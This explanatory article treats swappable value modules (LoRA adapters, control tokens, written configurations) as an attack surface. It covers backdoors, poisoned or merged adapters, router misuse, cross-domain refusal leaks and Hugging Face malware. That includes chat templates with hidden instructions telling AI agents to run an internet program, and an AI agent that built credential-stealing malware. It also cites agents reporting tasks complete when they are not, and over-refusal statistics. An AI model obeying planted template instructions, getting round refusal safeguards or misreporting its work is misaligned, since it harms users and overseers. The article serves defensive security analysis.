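# Swappable value modules as an attack surface for changing model behavior

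## What a swappable value module is and how it can be attacked

A value module is a replaceable part of an AI system that contains behavioral rules, such as what to refuse and for whom. The operator can swap modules without changing the rest of the system, so one model can follow different rules for different customers without retraining. However, anyone who alters the module, replaces it, or obtains one meant for someone else can also change the model's behavior without modifying the model.

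For example, a company might run a chemistry assistant on a base model, a language model that its developer has trained to refuse dangerous requests. The company never changes the base model's own weights (the numbers that determine its output). A default module serves the public and declines detailed questions about toxic agents. A looser module answers them for toxicologists whose credentials the company has verified. A component called a router selects which module or model handles each request. A user's authorization scope is the set of modules that user may use, which for a member of the public is only the default module.

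The closest published design is *Palette* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026), which trains one small module for each sensitive domain. The provider keeps the modules on its servers and loads them according to the user's verified scope, so users receive the model's answers but not the module files. The paper's main measure is the refusal rate, the share of requests in a domain that the model declines. With the chemistry module loaded, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's refusal rate on expert-level chemical security questions fell from 96.4% to 7.2%. Its refusal rate on biosecurity questions also fell, unintentionally, from 93.3% to 75.2%, while its refusal rate on cybersecurity questions barely changed. So even without an attack, a module can reduce refusals outside its intended domain.

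Tan and colleagues' modules are adapters, small files of extra weights that change a base model's behavior when loaded. A value module can also be a control token, a special input symbol that a model has learned to associate with a set of rules. *Toward Stable Value Alignment* (2026) describes a separate, plug-and-play network that runs beside the main model, evaluates its internal state as it generates text, and uses that evaluation to guide the output. Most of the attack research concerns adapters, so the details below are about them.

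### How an adapter changes a model

The commonest kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheap way to specialize large models. They leave each original weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and train a correction beside it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, $B$ maps those to $d$ outputs, and the model adds the result to the output of $W_0$. The constant $\alpha$ controls the size of this correction. $B$ is all zeros before training, so an untrained adapter doesn't change the model's output.

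A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has 4,096 × 16 numbers in each of $B$ and $A$, or 131,072 in total, which is 0.78% of the original. At two bytes per number, the adapter takes 256 kilobytes and the full matrix takes 32 megabytes. Real adapters cover many matrices, so their files are bigger, but they are still easy to move around. In an example from Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, the manual for a widely used adapter library, the adapter for a 350-million-parameter model consists of a configuration file and a 6.3-megabyte file of weights. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the storage needed per task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. By their count, a hundred customized versions take about 354 gigabytes including the base model, while a hundred full copies would take 35 terabytes.

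An operator can load an adapter in two ways. The first is to add $BA$ to $W_0$ and run the sum as an ordinary model. To switch tasks, the operator subtracts the old $BA$ and adds a new one. The second is to keep the adapter separate from the base weights. *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, notes that a single server can hold many adapters in memory and use them simultaneously. The chemistry assistant needs separate adapters because toxicologists and the public write to it at the same time. A separate adapter is also a file that someone can inspect, test and remove. Once the operator adds it to the weights, only the sum remains, and recovering $W_0$ by subtraction requires an exact copy of the $BA$ that was added.

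### Why a small file can have a large effect

The 0.78% figure refers to how many numbers the file stores. The product $BA$ is still a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so it can change every one of the 16.8 million weights. The rank limits the change in each matrix to at most sixteen independent directions.

An adapter usually has enough capacity for training that shapes a model's manners and habits. Thinking Machines compared adapters with full retraining and found equal performance on small and medium-sized instruction datasets. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from a reward for each answer, adapters matched full retraining even at rank 1. Learning slows down when the dataset is too large for the adapter, but changing what a model refuses seems to need little capacity. Tan and colleagues reduced chemistry refusals by adapting only one of the network's dozens of blocks.

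An adapter can be as small as 26 bytes. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers and brought a Qwen2.5 model to 91% on a test of school mathematics problems. The size of the gain is unclear because the paper gives the untrained score as 76% in the text and 88.2% in a results table. The result also does not carry over to every model. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) found that the smallest adapters of this type changed accuracy by at most 1.9 points on the two main mathematics tasks for Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models. Both papers tested mathematics, not refusal, so they do not show that 26 bytes could undo a safety policy. Even so, the 13-parameter result makes file size a poor basis for deciding that an adapter is harmless.

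Refusal also corresponds to a fairly simple pattern inside the model. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations, as the model processes a request. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a direction among those numbers, in 13 open chat models, that tracks whether the model will refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found several distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, although strengthening any of them raised the refusal rate in nearly the same way. Some later methods measure how far a request's activations lie along such a direction. *EmoRSS* (2026) uses this measurement to study models that refuse harmless requests because the requests are worded emotionally.

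### Backdoors, drift and how researchers count them

A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only under a condition chosen by the attacker, and the input that activates it is the trigger. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey of attacks and defenses, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that a trigger can be a topic or a cue in another language, not just a secret password, and they prefer to treat triggers as a class of patterns. They distinguish backdoors from safety drift, a general shift in what the model refuses that needs no trigger, though one module can have both faults.

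The difference determines what a test can find. Suppose the toxicologists' module has drifted and now answers dangerous biology questions too. A tester who asks it a hundred biology questions will notice. If the module has a backdoor instead, it may properly refuse all hundred questions because none of them contains the trigger.

Researchers measure the strength of an attack by its success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended behavior appears. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions. Arditi and colleagues measured a success rate of 22.6% on an altered Llama-2 model with its default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 79.9% without it. Refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock apology phrase, and acknowledged that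 this method does not show whether the rest of the reply is harmful. Joad and colleagues used a trained classifier and counted refusals of harmless requests separately, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. For the tests that operators run on modules, the equivalent measure is the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that a test wrongly flags.

### Four points of attack

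The chemistry assistant is open to attack at four points.

| Point of attack | Attacker | Access needed | Property lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The module itself | Someone who trains it, supplies its training data or edits the file | Influence over the data, or write access to the weights | Integrity: the module no longer follows the rules its owner specified |
| Its source | Someone who poses as a trusted supplier or takes over the supplier's account | A publishing account, but none of the operator's machines | Provenance: the operator no longer knows whose file it is |
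| Its combination with others | Someone who contributes one ingredient or controls the merging service | A place in the merge | Tested safety: earlier tests of the parts no longer cover the result |
| The decision about who receives it | A user without entitlement, or an insider | False or stolen credentials, or influence over the router | Authorization: the looser rules apply to the wrong person |

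Attacks on the module itself can require little access. According to Li and colleagues, most studies assume an attacker who can slip bad examples into the training data but never sees the model's weights. An honest person may therefore train the toxicologists' module and still deliver a compromised one.

The source matters because many operators download modules instead of training their own. They get them from a hub, a public site where anyone can publish models and adapters; the best known is Hugging Face. Operators want a hub to provide provenance, which is verifiable evidence of who made a file, from what, and whether it has changed since. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, an entry in a list of security risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that sets widely used software guidelines, finds no strong assurance of this kind for published models. A model's documentation describes it but doesn't guarantee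 its origin, and an attacker can compromise a supplier's account or open one that looks similar. The new edition of the list, which OWASP (2026) issued in August, now names adapters among the components that attackers can poison, tamper with or replace, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

Combination is harder to picture. Merging means adding or averaging the weights of several adapters or models into one, and operators have a good reason to do it. With ten sensitive domains there are 1,024 possible authorization scopes, counting the empty one. Tan and colleagues avoid training a module for each by training ten and adding together the ones a user needs. That saves the training, but each sum is still a model that nobody may have tested. Ostapenko, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs*,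 combine adapters by taking weighted sums of the $A$ matrices and of the $B$ matrices separately. For two adapters with equal weights of one half, the product is then

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(B_1+B_2)(A_1+A_2) = \tfrac{1}{4}(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1)$$

and the last two terms belong to neither adapter. They need not do any harm, but a separate test of each adapter would never exercise them. OWASP warns that attackers can exploit merging to get past reviews.

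The fourth point of attack is the router's choice of module, which an attacker may be able to exploit without changing any files. Ostapenko and colleagues built their router to improve performance on new tasks. At each layer, it compares the model's internal state with each adapter and selects the best matches, but it receives no information about who is asking. If the chemistry company relied on such a router alone, a member of the public could reach the looser module by asking a question a toxicologist would ask. Tan and colleagues' method selects modules by verified scope, but it starts after the provider has checked the user's credentials, so its safety depends on a check they did not build or test. Li and colleagues' survey does not cover impostors, because its four types of attacker all work through training data, weights, published adapters or a fine-tuning service.

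### Malicious code, changed behavior and the wrong user

People often use "malicious adapter" to mean one of three different problems, and a defense against one may do nothing about the others.

A malicious model file can compromise the computer that opens it. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that loading a pickle file, long the default format for saving models in the PyTorch software library, can run arbitrary code. The damage happens before the model produces any answers. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* adds that security specialists know the danger well but much of the machine learning community does not. The main remedy is to change the file format. Safetensors, the replacement that the audit examined, stores weights without that risk.

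A file with no malicious code can still hold weights that change the model's behavior for the worse. Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat how OpenShift AI mitigates risk* (2026) makes this point about adapters in safetensors format, which are small, portable and easy to swap into a running system without anyone monitoring them. Red Hat sells a product meant to address the problem, but the point holds because malware scanners look for code and these files contain only numbers. OWASP doesn't separate the two threats in its scenario of a tampered LoRA adapter containing "hidden vulnerabilities and malicious code". A better file scanner helps only with malicious code. To catch harmful weights, operators need to test what the model does with the adapter loaded.

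A module can also work exactly as its maker intended but be used by the wrong person. Suppose someone with a borrowed hospital login reaches the toxicologists' module. The file hasn't been tampered with, its provenance is in order, and it answers questions about toxic agents just as it did in testing. Examining the module won't reveal a fault, because the fault lies in the decision to grant access. Keeping modules on the provider's servers, as Tan and colleagues propose, at least lets the provider cut that person off later. If the file leaks and anyone can download the base model, whoever has the file can run the two together on their own computer, where the company's router can't block them.

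## Deciding which rules to put in a module

Every module is one more part to protect, so an operator needs a good reason to take a rule out of the base model and make it swappable. The usual reason is that the right answer depends on who is asking. *MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists age, region and professional role among the relevant factors. An adult can ask about betting, but a child perhaps should not, and some material is legal in one country and illegal in another. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of video game developers, who need violent dialogue that a general-purpose model may decline to write. Tan and colleagues mention a vaccine researcher who asks about a Nipah virus sample.

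### How often one fixed policy refuses the wrong people

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 requests to language models from a student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening (closing weaknesses before an attacker finds them) and 34.3% of those for analyzing malware, but none for reading system logs. The models seem to have reacted to language that defenders share with attackers. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words like "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others.

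The three models date from 2024, and their individual rates ranged from 6.6% to 19.5%. Campbell and colleagues also counted vague, watered-down replies as refusals, so the share of flat refusals was lower. The study is good evidence that the problem exists, but it doesn't give the rate for a current model.

Telling the model that a request was authorized made it more likely to refuse. It refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorization, for example by saying that the writer was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers reworded the first group without the claim, the rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues want models to take authorization into account, but a typed claim is weak evidence because an attacker can type it too. An operator can avoid the problem by checking credentials before the conversation starts and choosing the rules to match.

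Anthropic already offers one model under two sets of rules. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the same model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. A layer of safety classifiers separates the two products, according to The Hacker News (2026), so the swappable part sits outside the model's weights. When the classifiers flag a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system passes it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic (2026) kept this arrangement for version 5.1 in September.

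### Four places to keep a rule

Researchers have tried putting the rules in several other places. Zhang and colleagues write them in ordinary language in the system prompt, Peng and colleagues use control tokens, and Tan and colleagues use adapters. In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), an early design, a main model consults several smaller models that each represent a community.

| Design | Where the rule lives | Who can change it | What happens if it is missing |
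|---|---|---|---|
| Written configuration (Zhang and colleagues) | Text in the system prompt | An authorized customer drafts it; the provider reviews and edits it | The model returns to its trained defaults, losing extra permissions and extra bans alike |
| Control tokens (Peng and colleagues) | A few learned vectors in front of the user's request | Whoever trains the tokens or runs the software that inserts them | The model answers requests it should refuse for this user |
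| Adapters (Tan and colleagues) | A small file of weights on the provider's server | The provider | The model refuses requests that this user is entitled to make |
| Community models (*Modular Pluralism*) | Separate small language models | Whoever trains or adds a community model | The main model still answers, without that community's view |

Written rules are the easiest to review, because a lawyer can read them. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, a safety expert at the customer's company drafts a configuration, which for a game studio might permit blood and dead bodies but forbid severed limbs. The provider corrects the draft and returns a private connection to the model with the approved text built in. The studio's ordinary users never have access to the configuration.

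Getting the model to follow the text is difficult. Zhang and colleagues score each reply by multiplying its helpfulness $h$, from 0 to 1, by $f$, which is 1 if the reply obeys the configuration and −1 if it breaks it. A refusal scores zero, and a helpful reply that breaks the rules scores below zero. GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.281 without the configuration. Adding the configuration to its prompt lowered the average to 0.251, and adding five worked examples as well lowered it to 0.222.

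Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models to follow configurations. On 200 prompts from five realistic settings, a human rater judged 77% of the trained Llama model's replies helpful and within the rules, and 8% (16 replies) helpful but in breach of them. For a Llama model that relied on prompting alone, the figures were 64.5% and 23.5%. A game studio could probably accept 16 such breaches, but the chemistry company couldn't if they concerned toxic agents. The configuration and the user's message are also both in the model's input, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the risk of prompt injection, in which a user includes text meant to override the rules.

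### Adding restrictions with control tokens

Control tokens are much harder to read than a written rule, but the model follows them more reliably. Peng and colleagues' tokens restrict a model that would otherwise answer. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, five tokens hold 20,480 numbers, or about 40 kilobytes.

To test the tokens, Peng and colleagues needed requests that an ordinary model accepts, because otherwise a refusal might come from the base model's own training. They generated requests about addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex, filtered them, and confirmed that several mainstream models answered them by default. The final set has 3,000 requests, with 500 in each category and 500 neutral ones, although the paper's introduction gives the total as 1,500. They held back 600 for the final test and used GPT-5 to judge the replies.

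They report two rates. Correct refusal is the share of restricted requests that the model declines. Over-refusal is the share of other requests that it declines by mistake while the restrictions are active. On Llama 3.1 8B, the results with five tokens per category were:

| Restrictions active | Prompting: correct refusal | Prompting: over-refusal | Adapter: correct refusal | Adapter: over-refusal | Tokens: correct refusal | Tokens: over-refusal |
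|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% | 10.2% | 99.4% | 7.3% | 99.8% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 13.6% | 99.5% | 6.6% | 99.8% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 51.7% | 11.2% | 98.3% | 6.3% | 100.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 44.5% | 13.9% | 98.9% | 6.1% | 100.0% | 1.8% |

Prompting got worse with each added restriction, and with four active the model failed to refuse more than half of the requests it should have. An adapter trained on the same task did nearly as well as the tokens, so the result is stronger evidence for training a module over writing instructions than for using tokens in particular. Larger models might follow written instructions better, but Peng and colleagues tested only this model and a 3-billion-parameter one.

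The near-perfect rates were also measured on cooperative requests. The test requests came from the same process as the training requests, and none tried to get around a restriction. *Refusal Tokens* (2024), which earlier used one token for each category of refusal, found that a token doesn't guarantee the matching behavior. An operator also can't assume that separately trained tokens will work together. When Peng and colleagues combined separately trained sets of tokens, correct refusal dropped to around 50% with two sets and 33% with three.

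Community models are a poor place for a prohibition. The default version of *Modular Pluralism* has six of them, trained on news and social media from the political left, center and right. They comment on a question, and the main model reads their comments before writing an answer. This works with commercial models whose weights are secret, and an operator can add a missing community later. For example, adding a model of African culture brought the system's answers closer to survey responses from Nigeria and Kenya. But only 51.2% of the comments were reflected in the final answer. That may be acceptable for a range of opinions, but a prohibition has to work more reliably. *Modular Pluralism* also warns that someone could plug in a community model trained on hateful material.

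### Leaks between domains without an attacker

Tan and colleagues' adapters work in the opposite direction from Peng and colleagues' tokens, because they restore answers that the base model refuses. Tan and colleagues tested them on expert-level questions about chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, selecting ones that an older Llama model refused. They also used a set of general harmful requests, such as requests for hate speech. These are the refusal rates on Llama 3.1 8B:

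| Module loaded | Chemistry | Biology | Cybersecurity | General harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 93.3% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Chemistry | 7.2% | 75.2% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Biology | 87.7% | 10.1% | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 93.5% | 85.4% | 2.9% | 85.2% |

Each module worked well for its own purpose, and nobody had tampered with the files or poisoned the training data. But the chemistry module also caused a drop of 18.1 percentage points on biology, which would give chemists some biology answers they weren't authorized to see.

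The leaked answers were about as accurate as those an authorized biologist would get. Tan and colleagues also scored the answers for correctness, counting refusals as wrong. With the chemistry module loaded, correct answers to biology questions rose from 5% to 18%. The model answered 24.8% of those questions, so about 73% of its answers were right. With the biology module loaded, it answered 89.9% of the questions and got 66% of the total right, which is also about 73%.

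The size of a leak is hard to guess from the names of the domains. The biology module lowered chemistry refusals by 8.7 points, half as much as the chemistry module lowered biology refusals. The cybersecurity module's largest leak was into general harm, where refusals fell by 14.1 points. On a Qwen model that also takes images, a module for illegal activity cut refusals of requests about physical harm from 100% to 62.0%.

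One possible cause is that different kinds of refusal share a core of internal features, which Joad and colleagues found alongside features specific to each category. A change aimed at one kind of refusal may therefore weaken related kinds.

Careful preparation can reduce how much a module weakens refusals outside its domain. Loading a hate speech module on Llama 3.1 8B lowered refusals of disinformation requests from 98.9% to 85.7%. A version that Tan and colleagues trained without singling out borderline cases from other domains lowered them to 63.2%. In the chemistry test, a rival method called CAST lowered biology refusals to 46.1%, a larger drop than with Tan and colleagues' method. Even the best version weakened some refusals outside its domain, so an operator has to measure a module's effects there as well as inside the domain.

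### Modules that tighten and modules that loosen

Engineers say that an electric lock fails open if it unlocks when the power goes out, and fails closed if it stays locked. Modules differ in the same way. Let $R$ be the set of requests that the base model refuses. A module that tightens the rules by adding a set $T$ makes the model refuse

$$R \cup T$$

while a module that loosens them for a set $L$ leaves

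$$R \setminus L$$

If either module disappears, the model goes back to refusing $R$. In the first case it then answers everything that only the module made it refuse, so the module fails open, as Peng and colleagues' tokens do. In the second it refuses requests that a legitimate user needs answered, so the module fails closed, as Tan and colleagues' adapters do. A written configuration can fail either way. Without a publisher's ban on alcohol in its stories, the model may write about a bar. It may also refuse to discuss bias in how criminals choose victims if a prosecutor's permission to discuss it is missing.

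For dangerous subjects, this favors a strict base model with modules that loosen it. If a crashed server or a deleted file makes a module unavailable, a toxicologist goes without an answer, but the public still can't get it. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 need more care because they share the same underlying model, so a request that somehow skipped Fable 5's classifiers could reach a model with fewer safeguards. An operator with a similar setup should make the service stop when the classifiers don't respond.

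A strict base protects only against a missing module. The model won't fall back to its strict rules if an attacker replaces the toxicologists' module with a worse one, or gets the router to load the original for the public. Attackers also have a reason to steal a module that loosens the rules, because they can use a copy of it. A teenager who wants to get past an age-restriction module has no use for a copy of its tokens and only needs to stop the system from inserting them.

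Failing closed can also do harm, because a hospital that depends on the looser module may need it most during a poisoning emergency. Campbell and colleagues raise a similar worry about automated security agents. A person can rephrase a refused request, they point out, but an agent may fail silently and report the task complete while the system is still exposed.

Sometimes a strict base isn't practical. If it refused every question about alcohol, most adults would need a loosening module for an ordinary conversation. A tightening module makes more sense there, provided that the serving software checks for the module's tokens and stops the request if they are absent. The operator also needs to insert those tokens by default when it doesn't know a user's age. The check is still necessary because this default doesn't help if the token file itself is missing.

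### What modularity gains and what it costs

Tan and colleagues suggest that modules could make safety rules easier to audit, reverse and update, because each module has a documented scope, the operator can remove it without changing the base model, and it can have its own versions. These expectations are sensible, but the experiments measured refusals and accuracy. They didn't test whether an auditor would find problems sooner or whether an operator could withdraw a module quickly.

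The leakage results make the claim about audits look optimistic. An auditor who read that the module covered chemistry would know its purpose but not all of its effects. The documentation also needs measured refusal rates for other domains.

A module is easy to remove while it remains a separate file. Removing it changes the model's later behavior, but users still have the answers they already received, and anyone who copied the file still has the copy. Removing a tightening module also makes the model more permissive, so removal isn't always safe even when it's easy.

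Separate versions let an operator correct the chemistry rules without changing the biology rules, but they also create more combinations to test. If an operator keeps an old and a new version of each of ten modules, a user may have the old version, the new one or neither for each module. That gives $3^{10}$, or 59,049, possible combinations, before counting versions of the base model. Tan and colleagues can train a module in minutes on one graphics card, so producing modules is unlikely to limit the operator. The operator also has to protect the files, the router and the records of who may use what. If only a handful of users need an exception, having staff answer their questions directly may be cheaper and safer than a module.

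### A procedure for sorting the rules

OpenAI, for example, describes a relatively small set of hard rules that users and developers can't override and a larger set of defaults that they can. In OpenAI's own consumer products, its *Model Spec* (2025) lets local versions change only the lowest level of rules, called guidelines, except where the law requires more. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) lists fixed limits that apply to every deployment, including not enabling weapons of mass destruction, terrorism or mass surveillance.

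A module can weaken a rule even when the operator leaves that rule in the base model. Tan and colleagues' cybersecurity module weakened refusals of general harmful requests without changing the base weights. For a rule to be fixed in practice, the operator has to test it with every module loaded. The most serious rules also need a separate filter that no module can change.

With that in mind, an operator could sort its rules as follows:

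1. Collect real requests from legitimate users and count the wrong refusals. If a rule causes few of them, leave it in the base model.
2. Keep any rule in the base model if breaking it once could contribute to mass harm, even when this inconveniences some professionals. The chemistry assistant should refuse to help a toxicologist make a weapon.
3. For each remaining rule, write down who needs an exception, what evidence they must show and which requests it covers. "Symptoms, detection and treatment of poisoning" is a better scope than "chemistry", because it leaves less for the module to unlock.
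4. Choose the direction. If a wrong answer could do serious harm, start strict and loosen. If most users need the answer and the harm is modest, start permissive and tighten, with a check that stops the service when the module is absent.
5. Give each module an owner and a review date, and tell users what it withholds. OpenAI promises that ChatGPT will state in each response what type of content it has left out for legal reasons, and why.
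6. List the neighboring domains that should stay the same, and set the largest acceptable drop in their refusal rates before training the module.

The last step would have caught the leaks described above. With a limit of five percentage points, all three of Tan and colleagues' expert-domain modules for Llama 3.1 8B would fail. The chemistry module would fail on biology, the biology module on chemistry, and the cybersecurity module on both biology and general harm. The operator would then have to narrow the module, retrain it with more examples from the affected domain, or leave the rule in the base model.

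## Getting adapters from a public hub

An operator who has decided what a module should do can train one or look for a published one. Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million public models for 2025 and said that more of its users were making adapters. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on November 26, 2026. A repository is the online folder where a publisher keeps a model's files and their earlier versions.

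*The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) reports that the hub hosts hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, but far fewer suit any one system. The paper's final pool held 958 adapters for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the base model with the most public adapters at the time. The pool excluded adapters that lacked license information or a safetensors file, were of unusual types, or had broken weights.

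### From the maker's computer to the running system

Suppose the chemistry company finds a toxicology adapter on the hub. Its maker chose a base model, gathered training examples, trained the adapter and uploaded a folder. The folder holds the adapter's weights, a configuration file that names the base model, and usually a description called a model card. It may also hold tokenizer files, which control how software splits text into the units a model reads, and a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model receives.

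Each change to the folder creates a new version, called a commit, with its own identifier. Other people may copy the files or convert them to another format, such as GGUF, which is popular for running models on one's own computer. The company then downloads a version, and its serving software attaches the adapter to the base model.

| Step | What the downloader can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
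| Training | The maker's description of the data, if there is one | Whether the data contained bad examples |
| Upload | The account's age and history, and whether the maker's official website links to it | Whether the account's owner or a thief uploaded the files |
| Storage on the hub | The commit and the results of the hub's scans | Whether the weights contain hidden behavior |
| Copying or conversion | Whether an exact copy matches the original | Whether a converted file has the same weights, unless the operator repeats the conversion |
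| Download | Whether each file matches a recorded fingerprint | Whether the recorded file was safe in the first place |
| Loading | Whether the base model is the one the adapter needs | How the two will behave together, which takes testing |

The fingerprint in the table is a hash, a short value computed from a file's contents. The usual method, SHA-256, gives 256 bits for a file of any size, and changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated value. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if the hashes match, the company can conclude that it has exactly the same file as before.

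### Adapters that fit the wrong model or do nothing

Many adapters fail for ordinary reasons. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, a paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, ran two checks on adapters that they found through the hub's search. First, the configuration file had to name exactly the base model they planned to use. Second, the adapter had to change that model's weights by a noticeable amount. They measured the size of the change as

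$$N = \sqrt{\sum_{\ell} \left\lVert \tfrac{\alpha}{r} B_\ell A_\ell \right\rVert_F^2}$$

where $\ell$ runs over all the matrices that the adapter modifies. To get $N$, one squares every number in every weight change, adds the squares and takes the square root. An adapter passed if $N$ was above 1.

They sampled 40 adapters for each of five base models. The last two columns give percentages of the adapters that loaded:

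| Base model | Passed both checks | Named a different base model | Had almost no effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4 of 40 | 81% | 8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 of 40 | 81% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3 of 40 | 91% | 3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0 of 40 | 96% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 of 40 | 43% | 29% |

The 182 adapters that failed, out of 200, are not necessarily defective. Nearly all the Mistral adapters, for example, named version 0.1 or 0.2 and may work well with those versions. The figures estimate how often someone who picks an adapter from the search results will get one that doesn't suit the chosen model. Of the 35 Llama 3.1 adapters that loaded, six passed, 15 named another base model and 10 had almost no effect, which leaves at least four failures unexplained. Perhaps their effect was too small to pass but too large to count as almost none.

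One adapter that failed was a 160-megabyte file listed on the hub as a coding specialist for Llama 3.1. Its $N$ was 0.02, and the model answered almost as it did without the adapter. This kind of fault could be dangerous in a module meant to restrict a model. A check that stops the service when the module is missing won't catch a module that is present but has almost no effect.

Another adapter's hub page presented it as suitable for Llama 3.1, but its configuration file named Llama 3. When Aharon and colleagues added it to a combination of four sound adapters, the model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 61.5% to 38.1%. They also compared the model's output with and without the adapter on ten short prompts, but this test barely distinguished the faulty adapter from the sound ones, whereas one line of the configuration file revealed the mismatch. The audit measured mathematics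 and coding, not refusals, so an operator shouldn't assume that a model with a mismatched adapter will still refuse harmful requests.

The four Llama adapters that passed and went into the experiments had $N$ between 1.07 and 16.62, so the lowest was barely above the cutoff of 1. A sound value module that modifies a single block, as Tan and colleagues' modules do, could fall below 1. It makes more sense to use $N$ to find adapters that do almost nothing than to reject every adapter below 1.

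Names are also weak evidence. The hub can hold copies of one base model under several names, so a strict comparison of names may reject a good adapter. A dishonest maker can also write the right name. Aharon and colleagues therefore also record hashes of the base models they used. They warn that an adapter can pass both checks and still contain a backdoor.

### Attacks on the downloader's computer

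Most attacks reported on Hugging Face in 2026 targeted the computer that loads the model. On May 7, the security company HiddenLayer identified a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a nearly word-for-word copy of the original model card and a program that steals information from Windows computers. The fake was among the hub's top trending repositories and showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it.

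A campaign that began in September used small fake versions of Qwen2, a Chinese language model. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that the company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts. The repositories had more than 32,000 downloads in total, including 28,412 of a single repository that contained no model. The attackers mined cryptocurrency on victims' servers and earned roughly $5,000, by Pluto Security's estimate.

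Hugging Face removed the first group of accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. It later blocked the most popular fake, but a copy from another account was still available at the end of October. The hub's automatic scanners had missed that fake because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats and didn't detect what its Python code would do.

On November 24, the security company JFrog found another campaign, this one to steal passwords and access keys from servers that run models. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent built the first fake model, tried it on its own machine and published its own keys by mistake. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day. The places where the agent collected stolen data contained no one else's data, so JFrog knows of no real victim.

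Both the Qwen2 campaign and the one JFrog found relied on a setting called `trust_remote_code`, which lets loading software run Python code that comes with a model. Leaving it off is good protection if the software enforces the setting. In July, Zafran Security published details of three serious flaws in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for image-generating models, that let a malicious repository run code even with the setting off. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* that the library ran its safety check at a different point from where it loaded the code.

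Hugging Face fixed the flaws on May 1, in version 0.38.0, almost three months before Zafran's article. Mascellino doesn't report any attack that used them. But people download the library about seven million times a month. An operator who hadn't updated it could have run an attacker's program even with remote code turned off.

### A change in the replies without a change in the weights

Düzgün's November scan, for the security project Malspark, found five malicious repositories, and these did alter model behavior. Two contained a Windows program that gives an attacker remote access to the computer. The other three aimed to make AI agents run a program from the internet. In all five, the attackers used the chat template to add instructions that the user never saw. The altered behavior didn't depend on changes to the weights, so a test of the weights alone would have missed it.

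All five were complete GGUF models, but an operator who downloads adapters has the same problem. Düzgün points out that models in safetensors and PyTorch formats carry the same kind of template in a separate file, often one of the tokenizer files. Adapter folders sometimes include tokenizer files too. The coding adapter with no effect, for instance, came with some that didn't match its base model's.

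One of the two publishers uploaded its models on November 22 and 24 with harmless templates, then replaced the templates on November 26. An operator who read the template and approved the model on November 25 could have loaded a different template two days later by requesting the latest version. Keeping the approved version would have avoided the new template but not the Windows program, which KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) says was already in the earlier files.

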